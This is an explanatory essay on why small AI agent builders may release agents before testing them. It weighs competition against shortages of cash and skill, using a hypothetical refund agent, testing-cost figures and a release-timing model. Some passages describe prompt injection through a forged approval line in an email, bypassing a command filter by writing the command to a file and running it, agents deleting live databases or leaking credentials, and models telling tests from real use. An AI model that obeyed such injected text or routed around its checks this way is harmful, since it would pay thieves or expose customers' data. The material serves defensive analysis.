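# Market pressures on small AI developers to release agents before testing them

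## Small agent builders and the tests they could run

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending email, with limited human involvement. Large technology companies sell the best-known agents, but many others come from small builders, meaning individuals or small firms without a dedicated testing or security team. They build on another company's model, called the base model, which they usually rent from a large developer. Better-staffed teams mostly work the same way. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied 20 deployments in depth for *Measuring Agents in Production* and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training.

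A builder with a working agent can test it before release, or release it and fix what breaks. A lack of money, time or skill for testing is a simpler explanation for a hasty release than competition, which people usually blame.

A hypothetical two-person company makes an agent for online shops. The agent reads a shop's customer email, looks up the order behind each complaint and issues a refund through the shop's payment provider when the shop's policy allows one. The founders rent the base model and pay by usage. Neither has worked in security, and they have cash for four months.

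### What the founders control

Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the harness (instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment it runs in. For the refund agent, it helps to split the environment into permissions and hosting, because different people decide on each.

| Layer | In the refund agent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Reads the email and picks the next step | The supplier trains it; the founders choose which one to rent |
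| Instructions | The refund policy in words, and when to call a person | The founders |
| Tools | Programs that search mail, look up orders and pay refunds | The founders, often using other people's code |
| Permissions | Which mailboxes and records, and how large a refund | The founders and the shop |
| Hosting | The servers, with the stored keys and logs | A cloud company runs the machines; the founders configure them |

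The founders cannot retrain the base model, but they control nearly everything else. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides accountability in much the same way. In its worked example, an attacker gets a customer-service chatbot to expose personal data. The model supplier is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The application developer, which is the founders' role, is responsible for the guardrails, the input checks and the limits on which data the chatbot could reach.

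Some of the tools will come from strangers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published in November 2024, lets any agent connect to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data, such as a mailbox search or database queries. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 public servers. A skill is a downloadable package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability, such as filling in a returns form. MCP servers and skills save the founders work, but they also bring in code or instructions that perhaps neither founder has read.

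### Why a tested model does not make a tested agent

Large developers test their models before release, and a two-person team short of time may be glad to rely on those tests alone. The best evidence against doing so comes from experiments that change an agent's surroundings but keep the model the same.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The deletion was publicly attributed to a set-up in which development work and the live site shared one database. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that situation offline in two versions, one where the software's routine tests ran against the live database and one where they ran against a temporary copy. Agents on current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. Across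 96 incidents rebuilt this way, five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. These results show that harm can depend heavily on a setting that the builder chose and the model's supplier never saw, but they are not failure rates for ordinary agents, because every case started from a known accident.

Combining components that are sound on their own can also create a fault. Li and colleagues gave agents eight trusted MCP servers and ordinary office tasks, with no attacker involved. Many of the tasks required only a summary, a report or a script. Agents on five models still moved passwords or access keys to places they did not belong in 11.5% to 41.3% of those runs. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the route the data took, such as from a browser into a local file.

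*Agent Smith in Action* (2026), an automated review of 10,121 MCP servers, describes a simple version of the problem. One tool writes files, and another runs commands but rejects dangerous ones. An agent with both can write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file, even though each tool would pass a check on its own.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The founders' refund agent has all three by design, because it holds customer records, reads email from strangers and writes back. It can also pay out money. The founders cannot remove any of these abilities without removing part of the product, so they have to make the agent safe by limiting how it combines them.

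Records of failures in working systems support the same conclusion. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 production incidents by where they began, and only 31 began in model-generated text. The rest started in document retrieval, tools, the logic that coordinates the steps, or the connections between components. The collection includes only incidents with a documented cause in systems with at least two interacting AI components, so it may well overstate the share of failures that start outside the generated text in a simple product.

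A model's safety record does carry over to some extent when the model is used in an agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models' scores on four safety benchmarks when the models answered directly and when they worked inside three common agent designs. Two of the designs changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question among several workers, lowered it by 7.3 points. But the effect varied widely between models. On the same questions about flattering the user, the third design lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. The benchmarks also graded only answers, such as whether a reply was biased or truthful, so they would not show whether an agent can refund the wrong person.

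### Three kinds of pre-release testing

**Task evaluation** checks whether the agent does its job. The builder writes sample cases, runs the agent on each several times and grades the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a case that would suit the founders, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund and the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and resolve the ticket. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Each case is run several times because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

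The information given to the grader matters as much as the test cases. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk in which the payment tool, like real payment systems, pays out whether or not anyone has checked the customer's eligibility. An AI grader given only the customer's request and the final reply could not tell a run that skipped the check from one that made it, because the replies were identical. When the same grader was given every step and instructed to check each one, it caught all the faults of this kind and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. But it missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had inserted into otherwise correct replies. The grader was a fairly small model, and the founders could rent a stronger one, but they would still have to give it the full record of each run.

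Task evaluation misses rare faults and situations that nobody thought to write a case for. If an agent mishandles one email in a hundred, fifty representative cases, each run once, have about a 40% chance of showing at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A shop that gets 200 complaints a week would see about two failures in that time. Good cases therefore target likely failures. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), for example, includes a credit that no available tool can issue, two customer accounts that look alike, and a refund far above the agent's limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a clean result weaker evidence than it used to be.

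**Red teaming** is a deliberate attempt, by or for the developer, to make the system fail or misbehave. For the refund agent, one founder might send an email with a hidden line saying that a manager has already approved a full refund. This is called prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent has to read. A determined attacker usually succeeds. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. If two founders spend an afternoon attacking their agent without success, they have learned only that the easy attacks do not work.

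A red team also finds only what it sets out to look for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares choosing methods to equipping a team that tests a bank's security. Lockpicks help the team test the doors but may get in the way if the weak point is the staff. Red teams testing agents usually look for attacks, but much of the recorded harm involved no attacker. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued, 62 had no attacker, while 88 of 89 demonstrations by researchers had one. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Their registry holds 92 failures without an adversary, while all 1,054 cases in a well-known attack benchmark depend on one. These figures don't show that attacks are a minor risk for the founders. Refund fraud is profitable, and public reports probably undercount it because a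 thief who has fooled an agent has every reason to keep quiet.

**Security review** means inspecting the agent's code, configuration, permissions and third-party components. It can answer questions that testing with sample emails can't, such as whether the key inside the refund tool allows a payment of any size to any account, or whether the agent can reach one shop's records while working for another. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists mistakes that developers of MCP servers make repeatedly, including relying on the agent to stay within its limits instead of checking its requests on the server. A $100 refund limit built into the refund tool holds even if the model ignores an instruction to stay under it.

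Code review also misses some problems. A reviewer cannot predict from the code how the model will handle an ambiguous complaint, and one who checks each tool separately will miss faults in how the tools work together. Borrowed components can change after the review. In the reconstructions by Wang and colleagues, tools or packages that were malicious or had changed after approval led to harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, more than any other cause.

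### Competition or lack of money

Suppose the founders try the agent by hand for a weekend and then release it. They might say that they had to launch before a rival did or that they were running out of money, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart.

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects from delaying release, because rivals arrive first or offer more. Scarcity is a lack of money, time, skill or users that limits testing even without rivals. "Competition makes safety worse" then means that a given builder would test more if it had fewer rivals and the same amount of money. "Scarcity makes safety worse" means that the builder would test more if it had more money and the same number of rivals.

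The founders' four months of cash would set a deadline even if they had no competitors. A rival planning to launch in six weeks would set a different deadline, which more cash would not change. A builder can face both pressures or neither. A rich company with no rivals may still skip testing because its customers cannot see the difference, or because other people bear the damage. The two pressures can also reinforce each other. If rivals force prices down, the founders run short of cash sooner, so part of their scarcity comes from competition. Holding m fixed leaves out that indirect effect, so a full account has to add it back.

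Besides testing an agent, developers can limit the damage it could do. Pan and colleagues found teams that did this by giving the agent read-only access or having a person step in after a few actions. The founders could cap refunds at $20 and send everything else to the shop's staff. That takes little work, but a rival's agent that handles every refund by itself may then look like the better product. Competition could therefore lead developers to loosen an agent's permissions even if they spend just as many hours testing it.

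The right remedy depends on whether a builder skips testing because it lacks money or because it fears falling behind rivals. Funding or free testing would help a builder that would test if it could afford to, but would do little for one that would spend the savings on catching up with a rival. Requiring every competitor to test would remove much of the disadvantage of delaying a release, though a builder with no cash may be unable to comply.

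Separating the effects of money and competition requires changing one while the other stays the same. A lottery could give some builders in a crowded market extra money while leaving their rivals as they are, and researchers could then compare the winners' testing with the losers'. To isolate competition, researchers could study a builder whose rival suddenly leaves the market, before the rival's customers bring that builder new income. Hobby projects offer weaker but more plentiful evidence. A volunteer who gives software away loses no sales when a release slips, so if such projects also skip testing, commercial rivalry cannot be the reason there. Well-funded firms with many rivals are the natural comparison, but investors are drawn to crowded markets, which makes the effects of money and rivalry hard to separate in practice.

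Published safety documents are a poor measure of how much builders test, because a builder may test and publish nothing. Even among 30 prominent agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found only four with agent-specific safety evaluations. Incident counts are limited too. Kumar and colleagues caution that their registry cannot yield failure rates, since nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. Its entries also describe how an agent failed, but not how much money or how many competitors its builder had.

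## What testing costs a builder with little money and few users

Lack of money explains why a builder skips a test only if the test costs more than the builder can spare. The computing needed to test many agents costs little, but outside testers and the founders' own working hours cost far more. A builder with few users also lacks the thousands of real cases that would reveal a rare failure.

### Fees, labour and outside testers

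Many developers start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. The builder pays the base model's supplier for every step the agent takes. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) compiled these fees from a public leaderboard and reported a median of roughly $800 per agent across eight benchmarks, though the paper itemises prices for only seven, whose medians add up to $790. The cheapest benchmark, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers, was also the closest to the refund agent's work. Its 50 tasks cost a median of $22 for one pass, or 44 cents a task. At that price, the founders could run 50 cases of their own five times each for about $110.

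Longer tasks cost more to test. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of 517 software repair tasks. A pass cost $2,270 with the most expensive of three models and $641 with the cheapest. One pass is seldom enough, because a team has to test again after changing the instructions, the tools or the base model. *EarlyEval* describes dozens of runs in a single development cycle. Thirty passes would cost $660 on the airline benchmark and $68,100 on SWE-bench Multimodal with the expensive model. The founders of the refund agent would hardly notice their fees, but fees alone could stop a small builder from testing a coding agent thoroughly.

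Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. That is less than $2 a run, and a builder testing one product doesn't need to compare the whole field. The labour matters more to a small team. Before the researchers wrote shared software for the job, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and the founders have about 17 weeks of cash.

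An outside red team costs even more. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* quotes $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the agent together with the servers and connections it relies on. These prices date from before November 2025. Forrester, a research firm, writes for corporate security departments, so a tester might charge less for a product as small as the refund agent. Forrester adds that infrastructure often goes untested because of the cost, which suggests that larger organisations economise on this work too.

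### A fixed cost spread over few customers

The price of a red team depends on the product and hardly at all on the number of users. A $25,000 test costs $250 per customer for a builder with 100 customers and 2.5 cents per customer for a company with a million. If the founders charge each shop $50 a month and have 100 shops, they take in $5,000 a month before paying for the base model. Forrester's cheapest test would then use up five months of revenue, even if they had no competitors.

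Competition makes it harder to recover the money spent on testing. The security researcher Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), points out that software is often expensive to develop but costs very little to copy. When sellers compete purely on price, the price falls towards the cost of one more copy, which leaves nothing to pay for development, including testing. A large rival could pay for a red team by adding three cents to each customer's bill, while the founders would have to add $250.

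A product with few users can also do less damage, which is a fair reason to test it less. If a $25,000 red-team test would save each customer $50 in losses, it would prevent $5,000 of harm among 100 customers and $50 million among a million. Founders with 100 customers could reasonably skip the test even if they cared about their customers' losses as much as their own.

That reasoning holds for each builder separately, but it leaves many people unprotected when there are many small builders. A thousand products with 100 customers each serve as many customers as one product with 100,000, but red-teaming them all would cost $25 million instead of $25,000. The harm can also extend beyond customers, since one shop's agent may hold the records of thousands of shoppers.

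### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the refund agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all go well, the founders can bound p by rejecting, by the usual standard, any value that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

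An agent that completes 50 test runs without failing could still have a failure rate of up to 6%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Fixing the fault behind a failure changes the agent, so strictly the founders should start counting again.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to public sets of prompts that test whether models produce harmful output. A model that produces harmful output for 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time. Even the largest set in the comparison, with 2,100 prompts, is too small.

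The founders could afford the $1,320 in fees for 3,000 runs at 44 cents each. It would be harder to collect 3,000 different, realistic complaints and check what the agent did with them. Checking alone would take 100 hours at two minutes a run. They could instead run 50 cases 60 times each, but they would mostly learn how consistently the agent handles those 50 cases.

A product with many users gets varied cases at no extra cost:

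| Product | Runs | Time to reach 3,000 runs | Frequency of a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot shop | 200 a week | 15 weeks | Once in 5 weeks |
| Small product | 200 a day | 15 days | Once in 5 days |
| Large product | 1 million a day | About 4 minutes | 1,000 times a day |

Testing with a single pilot shop would take 15 of the founders' 17 weeks. The large company can limit the damage by sending only 1% of its traffic to a new version and still get 3,000 runs in about seven hours. These are live runs, so customers suffer from failures until the builder fixes them.

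Comparing two versions takes even more traffic. In an A/B test, a company gives the old version to some users and the new version to others. Suppose a change cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The company needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A product with 200 runs a day would need about 23 days for this one comparison.

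A clean record also means little unless somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for people who assess medical treatments, tells reviewers who find no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. A shopper who receives too small a refund will complain, but one who receives too much may keep quiet. If the founders measure failures by counting complaints, they will count unreported overpayments as successes.

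The assumption that runs are independent and representative can also fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that test situations may differ from those an agent meets in use, and that several attempts may share a hidden cause. If the payment provider changes its data format, every refund could fail at once after months of success. The base model can change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some suppliers replaced a model without changing its name or telling customers, and a clean record with the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

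Large developers have the same difficulty. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero failure counts in developers' published evaluations. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model had attempted up to 30 times each. Neither count can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials.

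A builder with no users before release can still get some realistic test cases from one cooperative customer. A shop that gets 200 complaints a week has about 10,000 from the past year, and the founders could run the agent on those with a dummy payment tool. Pan and colleagues found five teams that had built their own test sets, four of which had used existing material such as logs and support tickets. The founders would need the shop's permission, and old complaints would not show how customers respond to the agent or try to trick it.

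### Attackers do not arrive at random

The rule of three assumes that failures occur at random, at the same rate in testing as in use. An agent might pay a refund it should refuse when an email contains a certain wording, which happens by chance in one email in a million. At 200 emails a day, honest customers would use that wording about once in 14 years, but a thief would search for it and then use it every day.

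In Anderson's example of this, a large piece of software has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Paddy, the attacker, has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs on staff and 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 bugs a year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. The stated hours actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes Anderson's argument stronger. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and still probably misses the bug Paddy found.

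Spending more on general testing would therefore do little to protect the founders from a patient attacker. Anderson considers several possible ways around this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but the attacker could make up for that with 100 helpers. A single change may remove a whole class of bugs at once, or the developers can make the security-critical part small enough to find all its bugs.

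The last of these, shrinking the critical parts, suits a two-person company. The founders cannot check every message a customer might send the agent, but they can read every line of the short refund tool that enforces their $100 limit. Anderson doubted that the big software platforms would shrink their critical parts, because doing so would make work harder for the developers who write applications for them, but the founders have no outside developers to please.

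Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws is effectively unlimited. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever behaves in a particular forbidden way. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but even a modest program has too many possible states for anyone to check them all. Specialised methods can still rule out particular kinds of flaw, so checking one small tool remains worthwhile.

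If Spring is right, no builder can finish testing, whatever its budget, so each has to decide when to stop. According to Spring, the main drawbacks of continuing are that it delays the release and takes up the developers' time and attention. A company with separate testing staff can keep testing while its developers build the next feature, but in a two-person company the same people do both.

### How teams test in practice

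Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had no benchmark set, meaning a curated collection of tasks with expected results. Those 15 relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live product, all of which work better with more users. In some regulated fields, building a test set had taken months of collecting and labelling data. One team customised its agent for each client, so no standard set would fit.

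Teams without a benchmark set can still have people check the agent's output. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods did so. But the interviewed teams said they put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security.

The 20 teams came from organisations ranging from start-ups to global companies, and all had an agent in use or on trial. The researchers found the first teams through their own professional contacts. The 75% figure is therefore not an estimate for small builders, but it suggests that lack of money is only part of the explanation, since the obstacles these teams described, such as missing data and differences between clients, also affect rich companies.

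*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI companies linked to a start-up accelerator, a rough match for small builders. Of the 50 companies invited, 27 replied between December 2025 and January 2026. Seven (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and nine checked a small set of sample answers by hand. Only three had structured test data and an automated way to run it. At 19 companies (70.4%), developers did the testing alongside their main work, and three more companies relied entirely on user feedback after release. Seventeen had little confidence that their latest change had improved the product.

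The sample is small, it comes from a single accelerator, and nearly half of the invited companies did not reply. The answers also concern quality more than safety. Sixteen companies named unstable output as a main technical challenge, while four named safety or compliance. Lu and colleagues report no questions about rivals or cash, so the answers don't show whether a developer who tests between other tasks has no colleague to hand the work to or is hurrying to launch first.

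For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models, identified 11 obstacles from the interviews, and then surveyed 86 other developers about them. Some interviewees tested their software by trying a few random examples. One interviewee explained why they didn't do more: "since we are a small company, we don't have a big budget".

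In the survey, 74% of respondents agreed that a lack of money and time was a challenge, but it had the second-lowest average score of the 11 obstacles. Lack of staff, which 83% agreed was a challenge, tied with poor documentation of the underlying models for the highest score, and 86% agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were a problem. The survey therefore suggests that a shortage of skills and staff is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

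Competition is not among the 11 obstacles. That counts slightly against it as an explanation, but Gao and colleagues asked about difficulties in handling failures, and a developer may not think of a rival's launch date as such a difficulty. The survey also combined money and time in a single item, although a rival can leave a well-funded team short of time. The respondents came from a paid online panel and worked on many kinds of AI software, and some interviewees belonged to large organisations.

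### What cheaper methods leave to pay for

Free tools and capable models have cut several of these costs, so lack of money may seem a weak excuse for not testing. Kapoor and colleagues give away the software they wrote for their leaderboard, which cuts the work of setting up a benchmark from weeks to hours. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) presents an early version of a free tool that runs the same checks on agents built with different software kits. Public prompt sets and open-source red-team tools let a builder launch hundreds of known attacks without hiring anyone.

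An AI model can also review code cheaply. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the more expensive models that Kapoor and colleagues tested, cost $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input. Ten thousand lines of code are very roughly 100,000 tokens, so having the model read them once would cost about $1.50, plus the charge for writing its findings.

Researchers have made benchmarks cheaper as well. Ndzomga proposes testing a new agent only on tasks of medium difficulty, which 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and changes the agents' ranking little. The shorter test predicts an agent's actual score much less reliably than its rank, especially when the software around the model is new. The founders could use it to choose between two base models, since they need only a ranking. But to decide whether the refund agent is safe enough to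 release, they need to know how often it fails.

The selection can also miss rare mistakes. The method leaves out tasks that 95% of agents complete, because they do little to separate good agents from bad ones. Paying the right customer should be such a task for the refund agent, but a 5% failure rate on it would be a disaster.

Shi and colleagues save money within each task instead. Their software monitors each run of an agent and stops it once the outcome looks predictable. On three benchmarks, this cut 13% to 26% of the steps, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. The predictor learned from more than 21,000 earlier runs by other agents on the same benchmarks. The founders have no such history for their own refund cases, and fees are the smallest part of the cost there anyway.

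Free attack collections have other limitations. StrongREJECT tests whether a model will help with harmful requests, and a model that refuses them all may still accept a forged note from a shop manager as genuine. Thieves can also use the free tools. Spring recommends that developers run any openly available method for finding flaws because some attacker probably will. Running these tools is worthwhile because it lets a builder fix the flaws an unskilled attacker would find first, but it gives the builder no lead over a skilled attacker.

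People still have to decide what counts as a failure. An AI reviewer can detect that the refund tool has no upper limit, but somebody has to write down whether the shop wants a manager to approve everything above $50. Wattamwar and colleagues advise against trusting an AI grader until people have labelled at least 100 examples and the grader's verdicts agree well with theirs. AI can also draft test cases, as it did for one of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed, but the founders must still judge whether the cases resemble what their customers write.

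Somebody also has to act on the results. Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search the records of their runs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one agent design had access to information from the test itself. They had to throw away the results of those runs, on which they had already spent a significant sum.

With free tools, testing mostly takes the founders' own time. Suppose they need a week to agree on and write the test cases, two days to label sample runs, and two weeks to fix the problems they find. They might pay $200 in fees, but the work would take more than three of their 17 weeks, and the product would earn nothing during that time.

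## How a builder chooses the release date

Each month the founders spend testing the refund agent, they forgo income and may lose customers to a rival. If they release it at once, its mistakes will cost money too. The simple model below compares these losses. Its numbers are invented, so it shows how the pressures interact but not how long a real builder should test.

### The cost of another month

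The founders test for t months before release. Each month, they forgo revenue of v and face a chance λ that a rival takes the market, which would cost them V. They therefore expect to lose v + λV a month, or (v + λV)t over the whole delay.

Testing lowers the harm the agent will do after release. With no testing the expected harm is D, and after t months it is D·exp(−kt), where k is the speed at which the founders find and fix flaws. The formula assumes that testers find flaws at a rate proportional to the number that remain. This assumption is common in software engineering, and *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) also adopts it. If k is 1, the first month removes 63% of the expected harm and the second removes 63% of the rest. Anderson's argument about Paddy and Brian suggests that harm from a patient attacker falls more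 slowly.

The founders pay only a share α of the harm, because shops and shoppers bear the rest. Their total cost is

C(t) = (v + λV)t + αD·exp(−kt)

They gain from further testing as long as another day of it saves them more than it costs. The two amounts are equal when v + λV = kαD·exp(−kt), and solving for t gives the best release date:

t* = (1/k) × ln(kαD / (v + λV))

If the ratio inside the logarithm is below 1, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, so the founders release the agent immediately.

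In this example, k is 1 and D is $200,000. The founders forgo $5,000 a month, which is what 100 shops would pay at $50 each. They also estimate a 10% chance each month of losing $150,000 to a rival, so λV is $15,000 a month.

| Share of harm the founders pay (α) | Rivals | Months of testing | Expected harm left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 2.3 | $20,000 |
| 100% | No | 3.7 | $5,000 |
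| 20% | Yes | 0.7 | $100,000 |
| 20% | No | 2.1 | $25,000 |

Removing the rivals adds 1.4 months of testing, regardless of what share of the harm the founders pay for. Making them pay for all the harm adds 1.6 months, with or without rivals. The two effects are similar only because of the numbers chosen. A builder that already forgoes $50,000 a month would cut its testing by just eight days if rivals threatened the same $15,000. In this model, competition shortens testing most for builders with little revenue of their own.

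Competition and bearing only part of the harm can also combine to make founders skip testing. Founders with rivals skip it once their share of the harm falls below 10%. Without rivals, they skip it only if their share falls below 2.5%.

A lack of skill lowers k, the speed of testing. If k drops to 0.5, founders who face rivals and pay for all the harm test for 3.2 months instead of 2.3, but if they pay for only 20% of it, they don't test at all. Better tools raise k. If it rises to 2, founders who face rivals and pay for all the harm test for only 1.5 months and leave half as much harm as they would with k at 1. Testing time is therefore a poor measure of how safe a product is.

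### When the cash runs out first

The founders have four months of cash. Testing for 3.7 months would leave them about nine days of money in which to find paying customers, so they could not afford it even without a rival. If they need three months after release to earn enough to live on, they can test for at most one month. If m is this limit, they will test for the shorter of t* and m.

If the founders pay for all the harm, they would like to test for 2.3 months with rivals or 3.7 months without. In both cases they run out of money and stop after one month, leaving about $73,600 in expected harm. Removing the rivals would therefore change nothing, while a grant for another 1.3 months of testing would reduce the expected harm to $20,000. A larger grant would not delay the release further, because founders with rivals would not want to test for more than 2.3 months.

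Founders who pay for only 20% of the harm and face rivals stop testing after 0.7 months. They have enough cash to test for one month, so a grant would not make them test any longer. If their rivals left the market, they would want to test for 2.1 months, but a lack of cash would stop them after one. Whether competition or cash limits their testing therefore depends on the market they are in.

Some evidence from ordinary software fits the cash-limited case. Laukkanen, Paasivaara and colleagues (2018) compared release engineering, the process of building, testing and delivering code to users, at a start-up and a large, mature company. The main obstacles to improving it were a lack of resources at the start-up and the numbers of stakeholders and products at the large company. Rivals were not the main obstacle at either company. A case study cannot show how common these obstacles are, and "resources"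 covers people as well as cash.

### Selling first and fixing later

So far the model treats release as the end of the builder's work, but software developers can also patch, or fix flaws in a product already in use. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a firm that chooses both when to release and how much to invest in patching. Their argument starts from the fact that a software firm writes a fix once and distributes copies for almost nothing, whereas a carmaker that finds a faulty brake has to repair every car, so its costs grow with sales.

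Patching is therefore a fixed cost, which is easier to justify in a larger market. We can use the numbers from the refund agent to show how this changes the release date, by comparing founders who have no rivals, enough cash and full responsibility for harm with a company that has 100 times as many customers. The company forgoes 100 times the revenue and risks 100 times the harm, so market size does not yet change the ratio in the formula, and both test for 3.7 months.

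Suppose both can also hire a patching team that costs $100,000 and prevents 80% of the harm from leftover faults. The team would save the founders about $8,000 in delay and harm, so they don't hire it. It would save the large company about $805,000, so the company does. Because each leftover fault now does less damage, the large company stops testing after 2.1 months. It releases its product with 12.5% of the original faults, compared with 2.5% for the founders' product.

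The 2006 published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* draws the same contrast with physical goods, where market size does not affect the choice of quality. It also finds that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist charges a high price and so serves fewer customers, which gives it less reason to patch bugs after release.

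The 2003 version adds a second firm. In this model, the competing firm whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its first release has more bugs, but customers can still be better off because they can use the product sooner and the firm spends more on patching it afterwards. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) uses data to examine whether real competitors patch faster.

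### Two awkward consequences

Early release can be good for users. In the example with the patching team, the large company's customers suffer the same expected harm as the founders' customers, $50 each, and get the product 1.6 months sooner.

A monopolist may even test for too long. Suppose the refund agent saves each shop $200 a month in work, of which the founders collect $50. A month's delay then costs the shops and the founders $20,000 between them, and releasing after 2.3 months is best for the whole group. Founders with no rivals and full responsibility for harm would wait 3.7 months, because they ignore the $150 that each shop loses for every month of delay. With the rivals from the first table, they would release after 2.3 months.

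Competition can correct excessive caution in builders who pay for the damage they cause, but it makes haste worse in builders who don't. If the founders pay for only 20% of the harm, they test for 2.1 months without rivals, which is nearly right, and for 0.7 months with them. The calculation leaves out that shops could use the rival's agent while they wait. They would then lose less from a delay, which would make longer testing more worthwhile.

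The other consequence is that, if patching is a fixed cost that only large sellers can recover, a builder with a small market should release later and with fewer bugs than a large one. August and Niculescu add that a released product's flaws come to light faster when more users send error reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. A product with 100 customers gets few reports, so its builder gains less from releasing early.

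Small builders may also start with more faults. August and Niculescu reproduce figures showing that organisations with ad hoc methods of managing software development had 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, while those with the most mature methods had 1.05. If D rises in proportion, an ad hoc builder with k at 1 needs about two more months of testing to reduce harm to the same level.

The survey by Lu and colleagues suggests that small AI companies do not behave this way, since few of those that replied had automated tests. Some factor that *Sell First, Fix Later* leaves out must be shortening their testing. A cash limit, a lack of skill or a low α would each have that effect. A small builder does have a reason to release early, though, because an error costs a firm less if it surfaces while the product has few users, as August and Niculescu point out. The founders could release to three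 shops, fix what goes wrong and then add more shops.

### Why an agent is harder to fix later

A patch can't undo harm that a fault has already caused. If a word processor crashes, the user restarts it, and an update later removes the bug. But if the refund agent pays a thief or emails one shopper's address to another, no update can recover the money or make the address private again. If patching could prevent only 20% of the harm from leftover faults, the large company in the example would save about $112,000 by hiring the $100,000 team. It would then release after 3.5 months, hardly earlier than with no patching.

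Builders can make more of an agent's actions reversible. If the refund tool holds each payment for 24 hours, the shop can cancel a mistaken refund, which makes it safer to sell the agent before testing it. But as with a low cap on refunds, a rival may win customers by leaving out the delay.

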